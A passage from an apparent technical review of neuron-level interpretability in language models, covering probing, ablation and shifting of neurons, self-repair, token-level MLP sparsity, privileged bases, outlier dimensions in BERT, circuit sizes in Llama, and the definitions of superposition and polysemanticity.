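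In almost half the cases, every ranking beat the random one, which beat every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In the others, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with random neurons, or even with a ranking's worst neurons, than the linear probe did with the neurons it ranked highest. In other cases the Gaussian probe scored lower than always guessing the most common value would, so the linear probe beat it even with poor neurons.

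Memorisation explains much of the Gaussian probe's success. Its selectivity was lower than the linear probe's once the sets of neurons were large enough, and it did well with poor neurons in most of the part-of-speech cases. Many words in that task are function words such as pronouns and determiners, which are easy to memorise.

The results supported the rankings more than the method used to evaluate them. A given probe usually did best with neurons from the top of a ranking, worse with random neurons, and worst with neurons from the bottom. The Gaussian ranking was the best for small sets, and even the linear probe did better with it than with its own ranking. For larger sets, the linear ranking was better. The small-set result gives some support to the claim of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues that a few dozen dimensions are enough for one attribute, since their choice of neurons also works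 well with a different probe.

### How far do the rankings agree?

If several methods pick the same neurons, those neurons might be special. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) compared six methods on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. For each tag, they ranked the 768 neurons of one layer at a time and compared the methods' top 10 to 50 neurons.

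Besides Probeless and the Gaussian method, they tested linear probes with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty, or both (the elastic net of Dalvi and colleagues). The sixth method, called IoU, checks how well the words on which a neuron is most active match the words with the tag. These are some of the overlaps they found in BERT:

| Methods | Highest reported overlap |
|---|---|
| Probeless and elastic net | 66% |
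| L1 and elastic net | 64% |
| Probeless and L1 | 55% |
| Probeless and IoU | 30% |
| L2 and any other method | 29% |
| Random neurons and any method | under 3% |

Only the best-matched pairs of methods shared over 60% of their top neurons, although Fan and colleagues summarise the result as if it applied to the methods in general. The Gaussian method had little in common with any of the others.

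Probeless and the penalised probes are closely related, so some of the agreement between them is built in. Fan and colleagues treat that agreement as important because the methods seem so different. As an L1 penalty gets weaker, the first neuron to gain a nonzero weight is the one whose average on the tagged words is furthest from its overall average. Fan and colleagues used equal numbers of words with and without the tag, so this neuron also ranks first in Probeless. Which neurons gain weights later also depends on how the neurons correlate.

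The neurons chosen with the L2 penalty overlapped little with those chosen by the other methods, yet they gave the most accurate probes of the methods whose accuracy Fan and colleagues report: 95% with 30 neurons and 98% with 100. Random neurons gave 81% and 92%, and guessing would give 50%. So a method can choose quite different neurons and do just as well, as one would expect if many sets of neurons carry the same information. Agreement between methods cannot show that the model uses the neurons, since all six methods choose them from activations and labels alone.

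### Removing neurons from a translation model

The direct way to find out is to change the neurons' values while the model is running. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, 2018) did this with recurrent models that translate from English. Each model had an encoder that processed the English sentence and a decoder that generated the translation. The encoder's top layer had 500 neurons.

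Their ranking used no labels. They trained 18 models on different target languages and different parts of a collection of United Nations documents, reasoning that a neuron is probably important if separately trained models develop something like it. Neuron $i$ of model $m$ gets the score

$$\mathrm{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{j,\;m' \neq m} \lvert \rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'}) \rvert$$

which is its strongest correlation with any neuron in any other model. This reads correlation in the opposite way from the redundancy studies, where a high correlation between two neurons in the same model is a reason to drop one of them.

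Bau and colleagues then ablated neurons by setting their activations to zero before the decoder used them. In an English–Spanish model, ablating the top 50 lowered the score by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. Ablating the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 to 3 points, so the model clearly depends on some neurons far more than on others.

Many of the important neurons had little to do with grammar. For three of the top ten, the word's position in the sentence explained over three quarters of the variation in activation, and the word's identity explained that much for three others. A probe for parts of speech is unlikely to pick out a neuron that tracks position, even if that neuron is important to the model.

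Some neurons did have a grammatical role. Bau and colleagues took the single neuron that best predicted tense and set it to a value typical of the present tense, or somewhat beyond it. This changed past-tense verbs to the present in 67% of cases, and BLEU fell by about 2 points. Changing present to past worked in 49% of cases. Number and gender were harder to change, and succeeded in only 37% and 21% of cases even when they changed five neurons. Bau and colleagues suggest that these properties are more distributed than tense.

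The correlation ranking may not work as well for transformers, because Wu and colleagues found that their individual neurons differ greatly from one separately trained model to another.

### Removing and shifting neurons in BERT

Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked neurons at one layer of multilingual BERT, on every word that had the attribute being studied, and let the remaining layers run as normal. They did this in English, Spanish and French, and looked at which word the model then predicted. For tense, they hoped for errors such as "made" in place of "makes", where the verb is right but the tense is wrong. "Prepared" would not count, because it is a different verb.

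Ablation had very little effect. In most cases, zeroing about 400 of the 768 neurons at layer 2, or 200 to 300 at layers 7 and 12, changed no predictions. When errors appeared, they were mostly common words like "and", then mostly punctuation after 600 to 700 neurons had been ablated. Sometimes ablating the lowest-ranked neurons first gave better results than starting with the highest-ranked.

The task was easy, however. Antverg and Belinkov did not mask any words, so the model only had to reproduce words it could see. Predicting a hidden word might require more of the neurons.

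Shifting the neurons worked much better than zeroing them. To turn value $z$ into value $z'$, they changed each selected neuron to

$$h_j' = h_j + \alpha_j\,\bigl(q_j(z') - q_j(z)\bigr)$$

where $\alpha_j$ is 8 for the highest-ranked neuron and falls towards 0 down the ranking. For Spanish gender at layer 2, shifting the top 50 neurons of the Probeless ranking produced the right word with the wrong gender in 37% of predictions. Ablating the same 50 neurons never did, and caused errors of any kind in only 1%.

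Shifting low-ranked neurons had no effect on the output. The neurons that predict an attribute therefore do overlap with those that later layers respond to. The table gives the results at layer 12, where each percentage is the share of predictions with the right word and the wrong value once shifting more neurons stopped helping:

| | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Probeless ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
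| English tense | 51%, 60 neurons | 41%, 120 neurons | 46%, 30 neurons |
| Spanish number | 23%, 150 neurons | 16%, 140 neurons | 40%, 80 neurons |
| Spanish gender | 26%, 130 neurons | 16%, 110 neurons | 35%, 60 neurons |

The Gaussian ranking did worst here, although it was the best at choosing small sets for a probe. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the neurons a probe can read an attribute from are not necessarily the ones the model uses for that attribute, and that Probeless is better at finding the ones the model uses.

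The comparison is somewhat biased towards Probeless. Probeless picks the neurons whose averages differ most between values, and the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to that same difference, so changing the same number of neurons produces a larger total change than with the other rankings. This is a milder version of a problem Antverg and Belinkov had criticised in earlier work, which tested a ranking with the probe that produced it.

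The shifts are also large. Suppose a neuron averages 0.3 on masculine words and 0.5 on feminine ones. With a coefficient of 8, the shift raises it from 0.3 to 1.9, far above its value on a typical feminine word. If the prediction changes, this shows that later layers respond to the neuron, but not that its ordinary values determine the gender of a word.

### Why a neuron in use can look redundant

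*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a toy example that may explain why shifting worked and zeroing did not. A network copies its input $X$, which is either 0 or 1, to two units, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1.

When $X = 1$, zeroing either $A$ or $B$ alone changes nothing, because the other still produces the 1. Both units therefore look redundant when tested one at a time, although zeroing both breaks the network. But when $X = 0$, setting $A$ to 1 changes the output, which shows that the network uses $A$. Zeroing a neuron in BERT is like zeroing $A$, and shifting it is like setting $A$ to 1. BERT may therefore use many of the 400 neurons that it can do without.

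In that example the backup is active all along. Networks can also compensate after damage, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements. They measured how much each layer directly raised the score, or logit, of the word the model was about to predict. Then they replaced each layer's output with that layer's output on an unrelated prompt and measured how far the score fell.

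For most prompts and layers, replacing a layer's output did less damage than the loss of its direct contribution alone would have done, even though replacement can also disrupt later layers. In one example, after McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, also lowered it less. The model compensated in these ways even though its developers had not used dropout, which would have trained it to cope with missing parts. BERT's developers did use dropout, so one might expect BERT to compensate at least as much.

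Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct word's score after ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect on it. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score, but the score falls by only 0.2 without it. Self-repair is then $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, and someone who looked only at the ablation would underestimate the head's contribution by 60%.

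Part of the compensation involves no backup component at all. The model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the scores. Removing a head usually makes the stream slightly smaller, so everything left in it counts for more. If $S$ is the size before ablation and $S'$ the size after, then for a head in the last layer

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

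If the score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the stream shrinks by about 2%, then $S/S' = 1.02$ and the score changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$. This drop is less than half of what the head contributed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. Zeroing a head can have an especially large effect on the size of the stream, and in one case it raised the correct word's score even though the head had been increasing that score.

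Self-repair is incomplete and varies greatly from word to word, so there is no simple way to correct for it. The evidence comes from attention heads and whole layers, so it is less clear how much a network compensates for losing a few output dimensions or MLP neurons, though the effect of normalisation should apply to anything that adds to the residual stream.

Facts in newer models are similarly resistant to damage. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many MLP neurons. So if a model still works after a neuron is removed, it can probably do without that neuron, but it may still have been using it before the removal.

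### How many neurons does a model need for one token?

The studies of BERT test which neurons matter for a property. Newer work instead measures how many MLP neurons a model needs to process a single token. Tigges and colleagues measured this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert in each layer that processes every token.

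The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons per layer. On each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 3,776, or 92.2%, to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. If the loss were 2, this would raise perplexity by about 6%. So most of the active neurons contribute little on any given token. The neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

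Choosing neurons by activation strength is fairly crude because it ignores the length of the vector that each activation multiplies. A weak activation with a long vector can matter more than a strong one with a short vector. A better rule might need fewer neurons, but self-repair may hide some of the harm from removing weakly activated neurons.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same rule to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that they have no experts and every token passes through the whole MLP. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons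 needed went up:

| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons kept per token | Growth in neurons kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Larger Gemma 3 models use a smaller share of their MLP neurons for a prediction but a larger number of them, which is possible because the largest model has 36 times as many as the smallest. Larger models are therefore "sparser" by share but not by number. The number is what matters for anyone who wants to understand a prediction by reading the neurons behind it.

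The smallest Gemma 3 model has about 37,000 MLP neurons, nearly the same as BERT-base, and needs more than a third of them on each token. The figure of 7.8% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is therefore not typical. It is low partly because of what it leaves out. Tigges and colleagues did not remove any neurons from the shared expert, and inneratom-ai found that counting it raises the share kept to about 18%. This implies that the shared expert has about 512 neurons per layer:

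$$\frac{320 + 512}{4{,}096 + 512} \approx 18\%$$

The study also ranked all the active neurons together, so that it could remove weak ones from the shared expert too. With this ranking, keeping about 12% of the active neurons led to the same rise in loss, so 88% were removable rather than 92%.

### The 92% of 2020 and the 92% of 2026

Dalvi and colleagues had found that a probe for one task can do without at least 92% of BERT's neurons. The new figure is almost the same but describes something different.

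| | BERT, 2020 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons counted | 9,984 output dimensions | 4,096 MLP neurons per layer in the chosen experts |
| Which ones stay | One fixed set for the whole task | A new set for every token |
| What has to work without the rest | A probe trained on the ones that stay | The model itself, with no retraining |
| Loss allowed | 3% of the oracle's accuracy | 2.9% rise in the model's loss |

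The most important difference is that the 2020 set is fixed. Once a researcher has found the 750 output dimensions for chunking, the probe no longer needs the other 9,234. In the 2026 experiment, a neuron among the weakest on one token may be among the strongest on the next, so one has to compute all 4,096 activations before choosing which 320 to keep.

To see how much this matters, imagine a single layer of 4,096 neurons in which every token needs 320. If it were always the same 320, one could delete the other 92.2% for good. If each token instead drew its 320 at random, the chance that a given neuron was needed at least once in $T$ tokens would be

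$$1 - 0.922^{T}$$

which is 98% after only 50 tokens. Almost no neuron would then be dispensable, although each token used fewer than 8% of them. Real models must lie somewhere between these extremes. The importance of extreme activations suggests that they are closer to the latter, because if the percentiles refer to each neuron's own activations, every neuron is in the influential range on about 6% of tokens.

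Counting the neurons that never reach the top 320 on any token of a large, varied collection of text would measure this directly. Those neurons would be candidates for permanent removal, whereas the 92.2% includes neurons that the model needs a few words later.

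## Would the answer change if a different unit were counted?

Both 92% figures are based on counts of neurons, so they depend on which numbers inside the network a researcher calls neurons. The same information can occupy one coordinate or hundreds, depending on the axes. This is a bigger problem for BERT's output dimensions than for MLP neurons, because the axes of the residual stream are largely arbitrary, while the architecture determines those of MLP neurons.

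### One property on two sets of axes

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and represents "plural" as (1, 0) and "singular" as (−1, 0). The first neuron carries all the information, so the encoding is focused. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees turns "plural" into (0.71, 0.71) and "singular" into (−0.71, −0.71). Both neurons now carry the information, so the encoding is distributed, even though the vectors are as far apart as before.

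A linear probe on all the neurons can do equally well either way. If $R$ is the rotation, $z$ the activations and $\theta$ the probe's weights for one label, then

$$(R\theta)\cdot(Rz) = \theta\cdot z$$

so rotating the weights along with the activations reproduces every prediction. The L2 penalty also stays the same, because rotation doesn't change the length of $\theta$. The L1 penalty does change: it is proportional to 1 for the weights (1, 0) and to 1.41 for (0.71, 0.71). A probe with an L1 penalty is therefore sensitive to the choice of axes even when it has access to every neuron.

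The effect is much larger in 768 dimensions. A random rotation spreads a direction of length 1 over all the coordinates, and each typically receives about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no question shifts the activations along one direction, up or down by 3 standard deviations, with independent noise of equal size in every direction. If that direction is one of the axes, a single neuron is enough. After a random rotation, a probe needs hundreds:

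| Neurons available to the probe | Accuracy, original axes (best neuron first) | Accuracy, rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 54% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 86% |
| 400 | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| 768 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Rotation can also make a distributed encoding look focused. A probe's predictions depend only on the differences between its labels' weights, and with $K$ labels these differences span at most $K-1$ dimensions. Some choice of axes therefore always allows $K-1$ of them to reproduce the probe exactly. For part-of-speech tagging, with 44 labels, 43 such axes would match the oracle, compared with the few hundred output dimensions that BERT needs. These 43 axes would be tailored to one probe, with no reason to think that they function as units in the model. Whether the original axes function as units is also in question, and depends on whether anything in the network distinguishes them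 from other directions.

### Why the architecture singles out MLP neurons

The nonlinearity in the MLP acts on each neuron separately, so its effect depends on the choice of axes. The original transformer's nonlinearity sets negative numbers to zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the nonlinearity leaves unchanged. Rotating it back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

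If a feature lies along a neuron's axis, the nonlinearity can switch it off without disturbing other features, which is harder if the feature lies along a diagonal. This favors features that line up with MLP neurons but doesn't require them to.

The residual stream has no such nonlinearity. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that every block reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding the output of another matrix. If one rotates the stream $r$ and adjusts these matrices to match,

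$$r' = Rr, \qquad W_{\text{in}}' = W_{\text{in}}R^{T}, \qquad W_{\text{out}}' = RW_{\text{out}}$$

then $W_{\text{in}}'r' = W_{\text{in}}r$, and each block receives exactly what it received before. The rotated model behaves identically, but all its output dimensions are different.

They leave normalisation out of their argument, which matters more for BERT than for most newer models. BERT normalises the stream itself after each addition, then multiplies every coordinate by its own learned gain. Unless the gains are all equal, rotating the stream before this multiplication gives a different result from rotating it afterwards. BERT's architecture therefore distinguishes the axes of its residual stream from other directions to some extent, though much less directly than a nonlinearity would.

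### Training singles out axes too

In large transformers, some coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. If the axes were arbitrary, large features should be spread over many coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of its 1,280 coordinates sometimes had a value above 6 or below −6.

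As a more general test, they used kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For one token's vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates and mean $\bar x$, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\right)^2}$$

If every feature points in a random direction, the coordinates should follow a normal distribution, for which $\kappa$ is 3. A single coordinate that is 20 times the standard deviation of the other 767 raises $\kappa$ to about 90. The real model's activations had a $\kappa$ far above 3, and a random rotation brought it down to almost exactly 3.

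The researchers then tested several explanations by training altered models:

- Normalisation was not the cause. A model with a version that treats all directions alike had tails at least as heavy.
- Rounding errors were an unlikely cause. Rotating the weights of a trained model barely changed its loss.
- A third model applied one fixed random rotation whenever a block read from the residual stream, and reversed it whenever a block wrote. The heavy tails appeared on the axes that the blocks used for their computations, and disappeared from the stream.
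- When every read and write had a different rotation, the heavy tails almost vanished, but the model still learned as well as the original.

The last result implies that a transformer doesn't need special axes in its residual stream. They seem to be a side effect of training, and to depend on many layers sharing the same axes. The main remaining possible cause was Adam, the optimiser that adjusted the weights. BERT's developers also used Adam.

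Adam divides the update for each weight by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. On the first step, this leaves little more than the gradient's sign. A gradient of (3, 1) therefore gives an update in the direction (1, 1). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the same gradient into (1.41, 2.83), which also gives an update in the direction (1, 1). In the original axes, this direction is (1.41, 0). The direction of Adam's update therefore depends on the choice of axes, unlike that of plain gradient descent.

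*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) tested this inside attention heads by training copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function and differed only in how their heads' internal axes were rotated. The copies remained equivalent under gradient descent but separated at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the matrices that determine what the heads attend to differed by 56%. This supports the mechanism, but the experiment did not rotate the residual stream.

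*Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* provides more direct evidence. It reproduced the outliers in a model with 12 million parameters, and found that the residual stream no longer had a privileged basis when plain stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam. Adam is therefore the likely cause, at least in small models. An optimiser that respects rotations, such as Muon, might then produce a residual stream whose axes are less special.

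The BERT output dimensions examined in the probing studies are therefore probably not arbitrary, but their special status may have little to do with language. Heavy tails show that some values are concentrated on the axes, but not that each axis corresponds to a property such as tense or number.

### A few very large dimensions in BERT

In BERT, the most obvious effect of special axes is a handful of outlier dimensions. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, found that dimension 557 held the smallest value in 96.6% of BERT-base's vectors. The vector that BERT adds to mark the first position in a text had the same outlier, and a probe for word position relied on that dimension more than on the average dimension. When they trained RoBERTa without position vectors, the outliers disappeared. But that model was very bad at its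 task, with a perplexity of 354 instead of 4.3, so the outliers may be missing because it learned much less.

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, searched the normalisation weights instead and identified dimensions 308 and 381. They noticed that BERT-base checkpoints from two repositories had outliers at different positions, which may be why the two studies name different dimensions. Zeroing the normalisation weights for 308 and 381 in all 12 layers, 48 numbers in total, raised BERT's loss on hidden words from 2.30 to 4.53 (a perplexity increase from about 10 to 93). Zeroing two random dimensions raised the loss only to 2.31.

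These two coordinates account for 24 of the 9,984 output dimensions. When Kovaleva and colleagues removed both from a fine-tuned BERT, scores on GLUE tasks fell by 8.6 to 44.1 points, so a network can depend heavily on very few of the neurons that a probing study counts. Scores fell by only 0.7 to 2.9 points when they removed the dimensions before fine-tuning, which shows that the network can learn to perform almost as well without them. As with masked and retrained probes, the damage comes partly from weights that no longer fit the activations.

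Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, seem to disagree with Kovaleva and colleagues about how much such dimensions matter. They measured the similarity of two words by the angle between their vectors, and found that one to five "rogue" dimensions dominated this measure in the later layers of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In XLNet's last layer, one dimension averaged 180 while the others averaged close to zero, yet setting it to zero hardly changed the model's predictions. But Kovaleva and colleagues raised XLNet's loss from 5.2 to 8.4 by disabling two dimensions. The results probably differ because Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed a dimension in one late layer at a time, whereas Kovaleva and colleagues disabled theirs in every layer. Kovaleva and colleagues also found that disabling the outliers in BERT's last layer alone did little harm.

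### What large values do to correlations and rankings

A large scale affects some measures of neurons and not others. The table gives the effect of multiplying one neuron's activations by ten, which follows from how each measure is defined:

| Measure | Effect |
|---|---|
| Correlation with another neuron | None |
| Weight in a linear probe | Falls to about a tenth |
| Difference between average activations (Probeless) | Rises tenfold |
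| Gaussian probe's selection | Little or none |
| Influence on the similarity of two layers (CKA) | Rises greatly |

Differences in scale don't affect the correlation clustering of BERT's neurons, but extreme values on particular words can. Timkey and van Schijndel found that rogue dimensions react strongly to full stops and to the first position in a text. Suppose two neurons are unrelated on ordinary words, with a variance of 1, but both jump by 10 on the 5% of words that are full stops. The jumps add $0.05 \times 0.95 \times 100 = 4.75$ to both the covariance and each variance, so the correlation is $4.75/5.75$, or 0.83. The clustering would merge these neurons even at the strict threshold of 0.3. Each layer has only a few such dimensions, though, so this can't have changed the overall counts much.

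Comparisons of whole layers are more vulnerable. If one coordinate has a standard deviation ten times that of each of the other 767 and all are uncorrelated, it accounts for about 93% of the quantity $\lVert X^TX\rVert^2$ in the formula for CKA. Two layers could then look nearly identical because they share that one coordinate. The high CKA between neighbouring layers of XLNet may be due in large part to its largest dimension.

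Probe weights and Probeless err in opposite directions when used to rank neurons. Luo and colleagues criticised the ranking of Durrani and colleagues for using only the weight, since a large weight contributes little when the neuron's value is near zero. They proposed multiplying the weight by the activation. This corrects for scale, but a neuron whose value is always 180 can contribute a lot to a label's score without helping to tell one word from another, because the probe can cancel that contribution with a constant.

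A simpler remedy is to standardise each neuron by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that this brought similarities between word vectors closer to human judgements in nearly all layers. It would also put probe weights on a common scale. But the neuron count would still depend on the choice of axes, because standardising treats each coordinate separately.

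### Similar layers made of different neurons

If the axes are partly accidental, that would also help explain why Wu and colleagues found different individual neurons in models whose layers were similar overall. Their comparison, which included BERT, XLNet and GPT-2, also tried to predict each neuron in one model from a weighted sum of all the neurons in a layer of another. Similarity between models was higher on this measure than on any of their others. So a neuron in BERT may have no single counterpart in XLNet, even though a combination of XLNet's neurons reproduces much of its behaviour.

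If one model's layer were a rotation of another's, the two layers would match as a whole even though their individual neurons matched poorly. Suppose model B's layer were a random rotation of model A's, with 768 uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance. CKA would be 1, and weighted sums of one model's neurons would predict every neuron in the other perfectly, but the best match for a single neuron would have a correlation of only about 0.12. Renumbering the neurons could not explain such poor matches, because Wu and colleagues searched the whole layer for the best one.

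Their result implies that a finding about a particular output dimension, such as "this neuron encodes determiners", is unlikely to carry over to another model. A finding about how many neurons a property needs might still carry over, if the axes of both models are about equally well aligned with the property. The result doesn't prove that the axes are arbitrary within any one model. Two models could each encode properties in single neurons but differ in which properties they encode that way, and the models from different families had also been trained on different text.

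Wu and colleagues also compared how localised information was at different depths. Their score is higher when a layer's neurons have close individual matches in other layers, relative to the layers' overall similarity. It mostly increased towards the top of the network, and fine-tuning lowered it in the top layers. This drop is compatible with tiny sets of neurons sufficing for some sentence tasks after fine-tuning. The score measures whether neurons have counterparts in other layers, whereas a minimal set can be small just because fine-tuning made many neurons encode the answer strongly.

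### Subject-verb agreement, counted in two units

Arora and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the choice of unit changes the count. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, chooses between singular and plural verbs. Their benchmark has four kinds of sentence:

| Structure | Example | Verb | Verb if the number of the subject changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
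| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

For each kind, they used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the units and 40 other pairs to test them. The outcome, $m$, is the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one.

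A circuit here is a set of units $C$ that is supposed to produce the behaviour. To test it, Arora and colleagues replaced every unit outside $C$ by its average activation and let the rest of the model run. If $m(M)$ is the outcome for the intact model, $m(C)$ the outcome with only the circuit working, $m(\bar C)$ the outcome with everything except the circuit working, and $m(\varnothing)$ the outcome with all units averaged, then

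$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the intact model prefers the right verb by 4.0 points and has no preference when every unit is set to its average activation. If the circuit alone gives a preference of 3.6 points and the remaining units alone give 0.4, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

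Arora and colleagues compared circuits made of MLP neurons with circuits made of the coordinates of the MLP's output. These describe the same computation before and after the MLP's last matrix. The neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller for the same quality, even though Llama has 3.5 times as many MLP neurons per layer (14,336) as output coordinates (4,096). Arora and colleagues suggest this is because only the MLP neurons have a privileged basis. An active neuron adds a vector that can affect all 4,096 coordinates, so one unit before the matrix can count as thousands after it.

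The choice of unit also affected where the behaviour seemed to occur. The highest-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring MLP neurons were spread more evenly across the layers.

The size of a circuit also depends on the method for ranking units. Arora and colleagues found the 100-fold difference with Integrated Gradients, which moves a unit's activation step by step from its value on one sentence of a pair to its value on the other, and averages how strongly the outcome responds. They then switched to RelP, which holds the attention weights, the normalisation and part of the MLP's nonlinearity fixed at their values on the given sentence. This simplifies the model enough that RelP needs one backward pass instead of ten. With RelP, about 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, roughly the same as the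 number of SAE features needed.

The figure of 200 counts a neuron once for each word where it appears, so the number of distinct neurons is probably somewhat lower. In the circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", for example, one neuron in layer 19 appears at three words. Counted this way, a six-token sentence has about 2.75 million units, and 200 is less than 0.01% of them.

Llama lost nearly all of its preference for the right verb when the 200 neurons were removed, so the remaining MLP neurons did not hold a usable copy of the information. This completeness result is stronger evidence of a focused encoding than the small sets of neurons found in BERT. A probe can do well with many different sets of BERT's neurons, so finding one small set reveals little about the rest.

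But the test is also narrow. The averaged neurons still carry whatever the sentences of one kind have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next, so the circuit only has to supply the difference between singular and plural. Attention also keeps working while the MLP neurons are averaged, and can carry the subject's number to the verb's position. So 200 is the number of MLP neurons Llama needs for this one choice, not for grammar as a whole.

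Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison in two Gemma 2 models and found that the result is not specific to Llama. In the 2-billion-parameter model, circuits made of MLP neurons were again about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. The advantage was also large in the 9-billion-parameter model.

### What this implies for the counts in BERT

BERT's output dimensions use the same coordinates as the outputs of its MLPs. If BERT resembles Llama in this respect, a computation that involves a few MLP neurons could show up in hundreds of output dimensions. A property that looks distributed in the probing studies might then be focused in the MLP. Comparisons between models could also mislead, since XLNet might seem more focused than BERT merely because its axes line up better with parts of speech.

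However, the factor of 100 can't be used to convert BERT's counts from one unit to another, because it comes from interventions on a single choice between two verb forms. BERT's probes had to assign one of dozens of labels to every word, and they did not test what the model uses. Probing BERT's MLP neurons might require more units than probing the residual stream for some tasks. The residual stream contains the word's embedding, which is enough for much of part-of-speech tagging, whereas an MLP neuron contains only what its own layer computed.

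Two experiments on BERT itself would help settle this. The first would apply the same random rotation to the output dimensions of every layer, which preserves the copying between layers, and then repeat the ranking. If the minimal sets grew much larger, the original axes would be well aligned with linguistic properties. If they stayed about the same size, the few hundred neurons needed for part-of-speech tagging would reflect how much information any few hundred coordinates contain. The second would train the same probes on BERT's 36,864 MLP neurons, where the architecture gives a reason to count individual neurons.

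## What do superposition and polysemanticity claim?

A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with MLP neurons, but a layer may have fewer neurons than there are useful features. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents the extra features anyway, in overlapping directions. Polysemanticity is the observation that a single neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated. Researchers often take polysemantic neurons as a sign of superposition, but neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons.

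### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) call polysemanticity a local property because studying a single neuron is enough to demonstrate it. They call superposition global because showing it conclusively requires identifying more features than the layer has neurons. Judging whether a neuron is polysemantic is somewhat subjective. A neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons may simply represent cutlery, but one that responds to dice and poetry has no obvious common theme.

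Superposition in a layer of neurons implies polysemanticity. If there are more features than neurons and every feature activates at least one neuron, some neurons must respond to more than one feature, though others may respond to just one. A word embedding, however, has no privileged basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) usually reserves the word "neuron" for the axes of a privileged basis, so in its terms an embedding can have superposition without having any neurons.

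Polysemantic neurons do not necessarily imply superposition. Neurons can respond to several features just because the feature directions are rotated relative to the neuron axes, even when the features are at right angles and there is a dimension for each. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by the feature directions rather than the neurons. The directions must overlap, and a decoder of a specified kind must be able to recover each feature to a given accuracy.

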